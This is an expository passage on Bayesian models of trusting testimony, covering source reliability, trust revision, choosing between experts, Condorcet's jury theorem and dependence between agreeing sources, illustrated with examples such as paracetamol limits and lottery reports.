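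The parent's belief should also depend on how they found the figure. Suppose they think ten round figures are equally likely to be the limit, and give an unknown page a 0.5 chance of being reliable. If they open the page and find 60 mg, and an unreliable page was equally likely to give any of the ten, their belief in 60 mg should rise from 0.1 to 0.55. If they instead ask a site whether the limit is 60 mg and it answers "yes", their belief should rise only to 0.25, assuming an unreliable site would say "yes" half the time. The 0.55 is probably too high, because careless writers are more likely to copy a figure already in circulation, such as another country's limit, than to choose one at random.

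### When the source offers evidence

Sources often report evidence for a claim instead of just making the claim. In an example from Merdes and colleagues, a doctor tells you that your blood test showed a raised level of a marker for a disease. Bovens and Hartmann's full model covers such cases. Suppose that h, r and a are all 0.5, and the marker is raised in 75% of people with the disease and 25% of people without it. The doctor's report should then raise your belief that you have the disease from 0.5 to 0.625. If the doctor had simply told you that you had the disease, your belief would have risen to 0.75.

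Better evidence would bring your belief closer to 0.75 but never above it, because the doctor might still be a randomiser. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, plotted a similar ceiling for a source trusted at 0.6. Belief levelled off short of certainty even when the reported evidence had a likelihood ratio of nearly ten trillion. An unknown website that cites impressive studies can therefore raise a reader's belief only up to a limit, unless the reader can check the studies.

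Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people combine source and evidence in roughly this way. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. Dave had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address beginning "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, from 0 to 10. They gave higher ratings for the better source and for more evidence, and especially high ratings for the two together, as the Bayesian account predicts. But that extra effect was much smaller than the effect of either source or evidence alone, and the experiment didn't test whether the ratings were the right size.

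### A source that may be a liar

The least reliable source in Bovens and Hartmann's model is uninformative, but a source can also be anti-reliable, meaning that it is more likely to report a claim when the claim is false than when it is true. A thermometer with its scale reversed reads "hot" when it is cold, and a systematic liar misreports on purpose. Anyone who knows that a source is anti-reliable can learn from it by believing the opposite of what it reports.

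Merdes and colleagues note that liars could be added to Bovens and Hartmann's model as a third kind of source. Even a small chance of a liar can make a large difference. The stranger who names ticket 37 might have a 50% chance of being reliable, a 40% chance of being a randomiser, and a 10% chance of being a liar who says "37" exactly when ticket 37 has lost. The report would then have a probability of 0.504 if the ticket won and 0.104 if it lost. The likelihood ratio would fall from 101 to less than 5, and your new belief would fall from 0.505 to about 0.05. The lottery reply to Hume therefore works only if it is very unlikely that anyone is trying to deceive us about that particular ticket.

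In a model by Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, a source's reliability can take any value from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and a source with reliability 0.5 answers at random. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, define reliability as the probability that the source gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question, given that it answers. They assume that this probability is the same whether the right answer is yes or no. The learner's trust is a probability distribution over these values, with density τ(x) at reliability x and mean t.

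Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, gives the equations for belief. If the source asserts the claim:

new belief = ht / [ht + (1 − h)(1 − t)]

If it denies the claim:

new belief = h(1 − t) / [h(1 − t) + (1 − h)t]

The learner also revises the whole distribution. After an assertion:

new τ(x) = τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [th + (1 − t)(1 − h)]

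The top of the fraction is the probability that a source with reliability x would make this report, and the bottom is the average of that probability over all the reliabilities the learner considers possible. After hearing the report, the learner gives more weight to the reliabilities that made it more likely than average and less to the others.

For one report, only the mean of the trust distribution affects the new belief. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the stranger has an average chance of 0.75 of being right before saying that ticket 37 won, and the report raises your belief from 0.01 to about 0.03. Olsson's model with a mean trust of 0.75 raises it by the same amount. The models differ in how far the report lowers your trust in the stranger. In Olsson's model, if your trust has the density 3x², which leans towards high reliability, its mean falls to about 0.61. In Bovens and Hartmann's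 model, the stranger's average chance of being right falls to 0.51. Reliable sources in that model never make mistakes, so one very improbable claim is almost enough to show that the stranger is a randomiser. Olsson's model allows for a stranger who is usually right but has made a mistake this time, which seems more realistic.

If the learner allows for liars, a report can also be evidence against the reported claim, as it is whenever mean trust is below 0.5. In a computer simulation in Olsson (2011), *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, Sherlock Holmes trusts his brother Mycroft at 0.189. When Mycroft denies a claim, Holmes's belief in it rises from 0.523 to 0.824. If mean trust is exactly 0.5, a report has no effect on belief, even if the learner is sure that the source isn't a randomiser but thinks it equally likely to be a perfect truth-teller or a perfect liar.

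Trust in the source changes differently from belief in the claim. Vallinder and Olsson show that mean trust rises if the learner already thought the claim more likely true than false, and falls if they thought it more likely false. Oddly, when a distrusted source says something the learner expected, the learner becomes less sure of the claim but trusts the source more.

Merdes and colleagues object that a learner's starting trust can determine whether a report is evidence for or against a claim. Two people with even priors and mean trusts of 0.55 and 0.45 would move in opposite directions on hearing the same report. They would be only ten percentage points apart after that one report, so this isn't very alarming by itself. Merdes and colleagues also point out that if systematic liars are rare, leaving them out of the model may make beliefs more accurate, because the learner will never mistake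 an honest source for a liar.

Vallinder and Olsson think their model suits strangers talking online, who have no history together and may not feel bound to trust each other. For a single report from such a stranger, it seems sensible to allow for liars but keep mean trust above 0.5. As Merdes and colleagues argue, people would hardly bother to communicate if what they said weren't true more often than not.

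However, Olsson's equations shouldn't be used for lottery results without changes. They assume that a source with 99% reliability will assert a false claim 1% of the time, whatever the claim is. A report that a particular ticket out of a million had won would have a likelihood ratio of only 99, leaving the learner about 0.01% sure of it. This repeats Hume's mistake. Olsson accepts that some sources don't fit the assumption, such as medical tests that are better at detecting a disease than at ruling it out.

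### Fixing reliability in advance

David Schum and Judea Pearl used a simpler approach, in which the learner decides beforehand how reliable the source is and uses the report only to revise their belief in the claim. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) describes a common version, which fixes the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. Researchers have measured these probabilities for many medical tests.

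This approach can work just as well for the learner's belief after a single report. Hahn and colleagues show that averaging over whether a source is reliable always leaves just two such numbers. They are 0.75 and 0.25 for the stranger giving directions. A learner who started with these numbers, without considering whether the stranger was reliable, would also become 75% sure that the hotel was to the left.

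But the same pair of numbers doesn't fit every question. The stranger's numbers were 0.75 and 0.25 when you asked whether ticket 37 had won, but 0.505 and 0.005 when you asked which ticket had won. A simpler formula, which Haenni and Hartmann trace to Laplace, uses only one number. If a source tells the truth with probability r and otherwise lies, the formula gives the claim a probability of r after one report. It leaves out the prior, so it is right only if the prior was 0.5. George Boole later gave a version that includes the prior.

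Fixing reliability makes more difference to how much the learner trusts the source's next answer. Suppose you asked the stranger whether ticket 37 won, were told "yes", and then ask the way to your hotel. With a fixed reliability, you would be 75% sure of the directions, as before. In Bovens and Hartmann's model you would be only 51% sure, and in Olsson's, with the density above, about 61%.

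## How can a learner find out how reliable a source is?

The calculation for the stranger who gave directions used an assumed starting trust of 0.5. A learner who deals with a source more than once can use its reports to estimate its reliability. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares two ways of doing so. In outcome-based updating, the learner checks the source's reports against facts established later. In expectation-based updating, the learner judges the source by how well its reports fit what the learner already believes, without finding out the facts.

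### Checking reports against outcomes

Suppose a weather site forecasts rain or no rain for your town each day. You check its forecasts for ten days and find that eight were right. You could estimate its reliability as the share of forecasts it got right, which is 80%. But the same method would give 100% for a site whose only checked forecast was correct, which is far too high.

A beta distribution avoids this problem. It is a curve over every possible reliability from 0 to 1, and two numbers determine its shape. If both are 1, the curve is flat, which means that the learner considers every reliability equally likely. The learner then adds 1 to the first number for each correct report and 1 to the second for each wrong one. The learner's trust is the mean of the curve, which is the first number divided by the sum of the two. From a flat start:

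trust = (correct reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

If a source has been right in eight of ten reports, the learner's trust in it is 9/12, or 0.75. If it has made one report and got it right, trust is only 0.67. With 80 correct reports in 100, trust would be 0.79. Each new report also changes trust less when the record is longer. One more mistake would lower 0.75 to 0.69, but it would lower 0.79 by less than 0.01.

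A single count can still mislead, as it would for the site that answered "yes" to every question. Suppose the weather site forecast "dry" on all ten days and eight of them were dry, so its trust is still 0.75. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) describes how to correct for this by estimating separately how often a source is right when the answer is yes and when it is no. The site was right on all eight dry days, which gives 9/10, and on neither of the two wet days, which gives 1/4. Its estimated chance of forecasting "dry" is therefore 90% before a dry day and 75% before a wet one. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, whereas a source that was right 75% of the time in both kinds of weather would have a ratio of 3.

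Outcome-based updating needs outcomes that the learner can check. A pregnancy test is a good example because everyone eventually finds out whether it was right. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that even here nobody observes the pregnancy itself, only a growing belly or later a baby. That is enough for practical purposes, because a baby is much better evidence of pregnancy than the result of an untested kit. A strict sceptic could still ask how we know that these observations are reliable, and then ask the same about the answer.

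The outcomes also have to concern the same subject as the claim being judged, and the source has to stay the same. If a weather site gets ten rain forecasts right and then new owners take over the site, those ten may not show how reliable next year's forecasts will be.

### Saving up trust and spending it

A dishonest source can take advantage of a learner who judges reliability by counting correct reports. Imagine a financial adviser who gives you twenty small tips, all of them correct, and then urges you to put your savings into a fund the adviser secretly owns. If you started with a uniform prior over the adviser's reliability, you would give the next tip a 21/22 chance of being correct, or about 95%. But a patient swindler would have given you the same twenty tips as an honest adviser, so they are no evidence that this adviser is honest.

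Twenty correct tips in a row can even make it more likely that your adviser is a swindler. Suppose that out of 100 advisers, 50 are honest and good at their job, 45 are honest but right only 60% of the time, and 5 are swindlers who are as good as the best advisers until the large tip. A poor adviser would get twenty tips right in a row only about once in 27,000 attempts, so this record rules out nearly all of the 45. That leaves the 50 good advisers and the 5 swindlers, so the probability that yours is a swindler has risen from 5% to about 9%.

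A record of accurate statements can be good evidence that a source is competent without being good evidence that it is honest. To judge honesty, a learner can ask what the source would have gained by lying on each earlier occasion. You have a reason to trust someone with your savings if they told you the truth when a lie would have earned them a fortune, but not if they were merely right about twenty trivial matters. However, a careful swindler will avoid any profitable lie that the victim could discover in time, so a learner may never see evidence that distinguishes the swindler from an honest source.

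### Judging a source by what you already believe

A learner often has no outcomes to check a source's claims against. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) gives the example of criminal trials, where a court usually has to judge witnesses without definite evidence of whether they are right.

In expectation-based updating, how much a learner should change their trust in a source depends on how sure they already were of its claim. In Olsson's model with a flat start, mean trust begins at 0.5. If the learner is certain the claim is true, trust rises to 0.67, as it would after one correct report in the outcome-based method. If the learner is only 80% sure, trust rises to 0.6, and at 50% it doesn't change. Outcome-based updating is therefore the special case in which the learner has become certain of the answer.

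A learner who is sure of something false can become worse at choosing whom to believe about other things, even if they follow Bayes' rule throughout. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a false claim and visits two unfamiliar sites, one that asserts it and one that denies it. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, assume the reader starts with a trust of 0.5 in each site and that an unreliable site is equally likely to say either thing. The reader's trust then rises to 0.64 for the site that is wrong and falls to 0.17 for the site that is right. If the reader later asks about something on which they have no opinion, an answer from the first site would make them 82% sure, and one from the second only 58% sure.

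People do seem to revise their trust in this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people, recruited mostly through mailing lists at Lund University, to rate the reliability of several sources from 0 to 10. They described one source, Michael, as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. The participants then read a claim by each source and rated the source again. Some read Michael's advice that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is lots to drink, and others read that it is valium. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.12.

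One strange claim lowered trust in a source more than twice as much as a sensible claim raised it. This isn't necessarily unfair, because Bovens and Hartmann's model can produce the same asymmetry. In the example of the reader with two sites, the reader's trust rose by 0.14 in one and fell by 0.33 in the other. A randomiser says sensible things quite often, so a sensible claim is only weak evidence that a source isn't one.

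In a companion experiment, Collins and colleagues asked 99 people to rate how convincing the claims were, before and after learning who had made them. A reliable source raised the ratings by 1.84 points, and an unreliable one lowered them by 0.72. Among 79 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an unreliable source lowered ratings by 1.73 points. If people had treated an unreliable source as a randomiser, its testimony should not have changed their ratings, so the drops fit Olsson's model better.

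But participants may not have thought that Michael the drug addict was more often wrong than right. They may have reasoned that if valium helped a cough, someone better qualified would recommend it. Participants also rated how "convincing" a claim was, which isn't quite the same as how probable it is.

### When the order of reports matters

Expectation-based updating becomes harder when the same source reports more than once. Suppose you ask a stranger twice whether your hotel is to the left, and the stranger says "yes" both times. Let your belief that the hotel is to the left, your trust in the stranger, and the chance that a randomiser would say "yes" all start at 0.5.

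You could consider both answers together. If the hotel is to the left, a reliable stranger will certainly say "yes" twice, and a randomiser who guesses afresh each time will do so with probability 0.25. The probability of two "yes" answers is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.625. If the hotel is to the right, only a randomiser could have said "yes" twice, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125. The likelihood ratio is 5, and your belief that the hotel is to the left rises to 0.83.

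Or you could update in steps. As before, the first "yes" takes your belief to 0.75 and leaves your trust at 0.5. If you start from these values for the second "yes", the likelihood ratio is 3 again, so the odds become 9 to 1 and your belief rises to 0.90.

The correct answer is 0.83. After the first "yes", the hotel's location and the stranger's reliability are no longer independent. If the stranger is reliable, the hotel is certainly to the left, and if not, the odds are still even. A learner who keeps only the two numbers 0.75 and 0.5 loses this connection and ends up as sure as if two different strangers had each said "yes" once. Even 0.83 may be too high, because someone who guessed "left" the first time will probably say "left" again. If guessers always repeated their first guess, the second answer would add no information, and the learner's belief should stay at 0.75.

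Merdes and colleagues explain that updating in steps also makes the result depend on the order of the reports. The effect can be large. The table gives the final belief that the hotel is to the left, with the same starting values.

| Answers from one stranger | Considered together | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Three times yes, then three times no | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Three times no, then three times yes | 0.50 | 0.20 |

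A stranger who says both "yes" and "no" can't be a perfectly reliable source, so in this model the six answers together should leave your opinion where it began. If you instead update after each answer, three answers of "yes" make you 97% sure of "yes" and raise your trust in the stranger to 0.73. The first "no" then looks like a mistake and cuts your trust to 0.13, so the last two barely change your opinion. A learner who hears the three "no" answers first ends up with the opposite opinion from the same six answers.

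Merdes and colleagues think the obvious advice, to consider all the reports together, has its own problems. A learner would have to foresee every report the source might make, or remember them all and redo the calculation after each new one. They also object that the learner isn't really learning about the source, since the final belief depends on their initial trust, and revised trust plays no separate part in reaching it. This second objection seems too harsh. In the joint calculation, the second "yes" moves belief less than the first because of what the first implied about the stranger, and the revised trust still matters when the learner asks the stranger about something else.

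### Does revising trust make beliefs more accurate?

Hahn and colleagues used simulations to test whether expectation-based updating helps. A simulated learner received ten reports from one source on a single yes-or-no question. The researchers varied the source's true reliability and the base rate (how often the claim was true) across 21 values each, from 0 to 1, and ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times.

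One learner used Olsson's equations, with a starting trust that averaged 2/3. Another kept its trust fixed at 0.66, and a third knew the source's true reliability. The researchers gave each final belief a Brier score, which is the square of its distance from the truth. Lower scores are better. A belief of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

When the learners began with a belief of 0.5, the one that revised its trust using Olsson's equations did about as well as the one with fixed trust, and slightly worse when the source was very reliable. Merdes and colleagues then added a learner that used Bovens and Hartmann's model in steps, and it was almost exactly as accurate as the one that used Olsson's equations.

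None of these learners could handle anti-reliable sources, although Olsson's model allows for them. A source that is right 10% of the time will deny a true claim in about nine reports out of ten, and so will a source that is right 90% of the time if the claim is false. A learner who has no idea whether the claim is true can't tell these cases apart, and mild initial trust will lead the learner to believe the anti-reliable source. Starting with a trust of exactly 0.5 doesn't help, because a learner using Olsson's equations then learns nothing from the source.

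The learners did better when they began with the true base rate. If nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true, the learner in Olsson's model came to trust the source about as much as its actual reliability warranted. Beliefs improved much less, although Olsson's learner now did noticeably better than the others when the source was anti-reliable. With very reliable sources and extreme base rates, Olsson's learner did worse than the learner with fixed trust, because it relied so heavily on its expectations that it almost ignored the reports.

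Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem. To solve it, a learner would have to estimate a source's reliability accurately from its reports, without any past outcomes, and then use that estimate to judge the same reports. Their conclusion is fair for ten reports on one question. But the simulated learner could judge the source well only on claims it already knew nearly enough about, where it needed the source least. In ordinary life, you can judge a website by its pages on subjects you know and then extend that trust to related subjects you don't, which the simulations didn't test. Merdes is also a little more hopeful in his summary of the results, where he says that the strategy can beat a fixed guess if the learner's background knowledge is accurate enough.

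### How differing trust can divide people

Two people can see the same evidence and disagree more afterwards, which psychologists call belief polarisation. The usual explanation is that people are less critical of evidence that suits them. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that it can also happen to people who follow Bayes' rule and have no such bias, if they trust different sources.

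In Bovens and Hartmann's model, one report can't polarise belief in a claim, because an assertion always raises belief at least a little. The report can still polarise trust, because learners who expected it will trust the source more and those who didn't will trust the source less.

Mixed reports can also push people's beliefs further apart. In Henderson and Gebharter's example, Alice and Bob are on a jury. Alice thinks the defendant is 75% likely to be guilty, and Bob thinks 25%. One source then reports evidence of guilt and another reports evidence of innocence. Alice gives the first source a 0.6 chance of being reliable and the second 0.4, while Bob gives the first 0.4 and the second 0.6. They agree that an unreliable source would report guilt 40% of the time. For Alice, the two reports together have a likelihood ratio of 2.25, which raises her belief in guilt to 87%. For Bob, the ratio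 is 0.76, which lowers his to 20%.

Neither juror used their opinion about guilt to decide how to weigh the reports. If both had started at 50%, Alice would have ended at 69% and Bob at 43%, so a difference in trust is enough to make two people disagree. But if Alice had started at 25% and Bob at 75%, the same reports and the same difference in trust would have moved them closer together. Henderson and Gebharter calculate that if every combination of starting values is equally likely, mixed evidence will polarise two learners in at most a quarter of cases.

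They don't think this explains the best-known experiment on polarisation. In 1979, Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. The participants had no reason to trust one study more than the other before reading them, and the model produces no polarisation when trust is equal. The model applies better to people who already have favourite newspapers.

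Revising trust in other people can entrench a disagreement. von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 learners who received evidence about a true claim and could pass on their opinions to their neighbours. Among learners who talked to each other, those who revised their trust were ahead at first, but those with fixed trust later overtook them when the evidence was right only 66% of the time. Some of the groups that revised trust had split into two camps, and each camp could come to treat the other's reports as evidence for its own view. The researchers tried only a few settings, so their results don't show how often this happens among real people.

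### How a novice can choose between experts

Expectation-based updating is little help to someone who has no opinions on a subject, or has good reason not to rely on them. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) calls this person a novice and asks how they could reasonably choose between two apparent experts who disagree. A scientist can judge a colleague partly by whether the colleague's views seem right, but a novice can't do this, so Goldman suggests five other kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

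A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how a debate between experts goes. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never manages one, this is some evidence that the first knows more. It isn't strong evidence, because the novice can't tell a good rebuttal from a bad one, and a person who is willing to make things up can always produce an answer. Goldman warns that a quick and smooth reply may show only that a witness was well coached. The parent with three web pages doesn't have this evidence either, because the pages' authors never reply to each other.

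A novice who counts the experts on each side also needs some idea of how they reached their opinions. Goldman argues that a guru's followers add no support to the guru's opinion if they would have repeated it whether or not it was true. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady disputes the general principle behind this argument.

Third-party appraisals include ratings by other experts, degrees and professional licences. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. So a qualification is good evidence only if the field is sound. He cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession has plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Credentials also can't settle a dispute when both sides have them. For example, well-qualified people support both the British and the American limits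 on paracetamol.

Mizrahi is more pessimistic in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. He cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. This is a good reason to be careful with an expert's hunches and forecasts, but a much weaker reason to doubt a pharmacist about a standard dose, because the pharmacist can look it up instead of judging under uncertainty.

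A source's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose that the nonprofit studies were always right and that both groups tested equally good drugs. Company studies would then have avoided an unfavourable conclusion for 33 of every 38 drugs that deserved one. A company study without an unfavourable conclusion would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15 in the drug's favour, so it should barely change a reader's opinion of the drug.

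The real ratio could be much higher, because companies may have paid for studies of their more promising drugs. But a novice who knows nothing else about two experts has good reason to prefer the one without a stake in the answer. This preference helps less when a whole field has the same bias. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate their evidence, and an outsider would struggle to notice because the experts would all agree.

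Goldman thinks past records may be the novice's best evidence. This seems puzzling, since a novice who could tell whether an expert's answers were right wouldn't need the expert. He answers that a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In 2001, only a specialist could work out whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. A novice who finds that someone has repeatedly got such predictions right can infer that this person knows something most people don't.

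Correct predictions are evidence of expertise only if an ordinary person would have got them wrong. Someone who predicts every morning that there will be no eclipse in Santa Fe will almost always be right without needing any expertise. But a novice may not need to keep a careful record of a source's predictions. In the simulations from *The emergent basis of expert trust*, agents simply became more likely to repeat interactions that had succeeded, and they came to defer more and more to those with greater expertise.

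Past records help less with the maximum dose of paracetamol, because a parent can't safely test it. Doctors who treat children after overdoses can compare the doses with the damage, but the parent would have to take the doctors' word for what they found.

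## When does agreement between sources count as more evidence?

Suppose the parent keeps searching and finds four more pages with a daily maximum of 60 mg per kilogram, so that five pages now agree. The parent knows much more than after reading one page if five authors each worked out the limit from separate evidence, but hardly any more if four of them copied the fifth. The simplest results about combining sources assume that nobody copied and that one source's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

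### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known of these results in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, states it for a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above 50%, and that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (using only odd sizes to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

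If three independent sources are each right 70% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, which adds 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such sources the figure is 83.7%, and with eleven it is 92.2%. But if each source is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more sources lowers that figure further.

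A learner who can see the individual votes can be more precise than the 78.4% figure, which averages over unanimous and split votes. The learner starts from even odds, multiplies them by 7/3 for each "yes" and divides them by 7/3 for each "no". Three "yes" votes bring the odds to about 12.7 to 1, so the learner should be 93% sure. If the vote is two to one, the dissenting vote cancels one of the others, and the learner should be only 70% sure of the majority's answer, as if a single source had spoken.

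Because opposing reports cancel, only the margin matters among independent sources that are equally reliable, so a vote of 51 to 49 is exactly as much evidence as a vote of 2 to 0. But a 51 to 49 vote should make the learner doubt those assumptions, because a hundred independent sources that are each right 70% of the time would usually split about 70 to 30.

### Weighting unequal sources

Sources are rarely equally reliable. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, prove what the best rule is when they differ. Suppose a source is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct. Its "yes" multiplies the odds on "yes" by p/(1 − p), and its "no" divides them by the same amount. If the sources are independent, the learner can simply multiply all these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition,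 so each source adds or subtracts a fixed weight:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

If "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, the learner should choose "yes" when the total is above zero and "no" when it is below. No other rule gives a better chance of being right.

| Source is right | Factor | Weight (natural log) | Equivalent number of 60% sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1 |
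| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

One source that is right 90% of the time outweighs five that are right 60% of the time, but not six. If the better source says "yes" and five weaker ones say "no", the odds on "yes" are 9 to 7.6, a probability of 54%. A sixth "no" lowers this to 44%. A source that is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as a "no" from a source that is right 60% of the time.

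Nitzan and Paroush show that when one source outweighs all the others together, the learner should follow it and ignore the rest. Giving every source an equal vote can be less accurate. If one source is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the five is right only 78.6% of the time.

The full rule also includes terms for the learner's prior and for what is at stake. Suppose the parent starts at even odds on whether 900 mg a day is safe, and thinks giving an unsafe dose would be nine times as bad as withholding a safe one. The parent should then give 900 mg only if the odds that it is safe are better than 9 to 1. If independent sources are each right 70% of the time, two that say "safe" give odds of only 5.4 to 1, while three give 12.7 to 1, which is enough.

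The learner has to know each p, an assumption that Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call very restrictive and often far from being fulfilled. But a mistake about p need not reduce accuracy much. Suppose the learner has five sources that are each right 60% of the time and a sixth that is right 70% of the time, but believes the sixth is right 90% of the time. The learner will follow the sixth source alone and be right 70% of the time, compared with 74% under the correct weights.

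The formula also needs to change for sources that are better at recognising one answer than the other, such as the site that answers "yes" to everything. Dietrich shows in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that the weights should in general be the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, even if the source gives a degree of belief instead of a vote. The "yes" site has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its weight is zero.

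### Averaging numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, a learner can average the sources' estimates even if no majority agrees on one. The classic example comes from Francis Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907). Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The middle of the 787 legible guesses was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the true weight of 1,198, and the mean was even closer.

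A simple identity explains part of this success:

(crowd's error)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the estimates

The crowd's error is the difference between the mean estimate and the truth, and the variance is the average squared difference between the estimates and their mean. To see why the identity holds, we can split each individual's error into two parts, the estimate minus the mean, and the mean minus the truth. When we square the sum and average over everyone, the cross term disappears because the estimates' differences from their mean add up to zero.

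Suppose three people estimate 90, 110 and 130, and the truth is 100. Their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The mean estimate is 110, and the squared distances from it are 400, 0 and 400, so the variance is 266.7. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 100, which is the square of the mean estimate's error of 10.

The identity is algebraic, so it holds even if everyone copied everyone else. It guarantees that the mean's squared error is no larger than the average squared error of the group's members, but not that the mean beats the best member. Here the mean only ties with the people who said 90 and 110. Variety also isn't good in itself. If the third person had said 150 instead of 130, the variance would have risen to 622, but the average individual squared error would have risen further, and the crowd's error would have been nearly 17.

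Averaging helps most when people err in different directions, so their mistakes cancel. It also requires that everyone be estimating the same quantity. If two pages give different limits on paracetamol because they report the rules of different countries, a parent who averages them gets a figure that is neither country's limit.

### Copies and common causes

Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources aren't independent. If five independent sources, each right 70% of the time, all say "yes", the likelihood ratio is (7/3)^5, or about 69, and a learner who began at even odds should be 98.6% sure. If four of the five are copies of the other one, the ratio is still 7/3 and the learner should be only 70% sure, because the copies would have repeated the original's "yes" whether or not it was true.

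Multiplying the ratios requires conditional independence, meaning that once the truth is known, one source's report doesn't help predict another's. Goldman points out that unconditional independence would be the wrong requirement. Two good sources will often agree simply because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time and they have no connection, they will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions.

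Sources can fail to be independent even if they have never been in contact. Voters in a secret ballot can't copy each other, but they may have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same faulty method or sat in the same overheated room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these common causes. They usually make people right or wrong together, which violates Condorcet's assumption of independence.

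Barnett gives an extreme example in *Belief Dependence*. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people judge it by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn says a chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. It seems clear that you should be undecided, because everyone who judged by strut was bound to give the same answer, even if they all discovered the method separately.

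If we condition on common causes, such as evidence that everyone saw, as well as on the truth, people's remaining mistakes may well be independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires. But the theorem also assumes that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and this fails for most people when the shared evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem allows for such cases, as long as they are rarer than equally strong cases in which the evidence points the right way. Larger groups still do better, but they no longer approach certainty. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way.

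For example, suppose the available evidence is good on nine questions out of ten, and each source is right 75% of the time on those questions. On the tenth question the evidence is misleading, and each source is right only 25% of the time. Each source is then right 70% of the time overall.

| Sources that all agree | Belief if independent | Belief with shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
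| 3 | 93% | 87% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 89.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

After five sources, adding more gains almost nothing, even if the total reaches a thousand. Getting past 90% would take a source with different evidence.

A second report can still be useful when it is based on the same evidence as the first. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) imagine that two friends, Alex and Jessie, both tell you that there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. You start out 50% sure, and Alex's report raises that to 68%. Jessie's report then raises it to 82% if the two heard separate weather forecasts, and to 76% if they heard the same one. Jessie's report still helps when they heard the same forecast because Alex might have misremembered it. But the forecast is right only 80% of the time, so no number of friends who had heard it could make you more than 80% sure.

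People seem to be better at allowing for some kinds of dependence than others. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, asked 100 people about economists who each predicted a stock market crash. Participants had thought a crash unlikely, and they trusted the first economist less after the prediction, then more as others made the same one. Their trust fell again when they learned that the economists had all been to the same school, as the Bayesian model predicts. But Pilditch and colleagues report that people tend not to notice how redundant sources are when they share evidence.

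### How many independent sources is a group worth?

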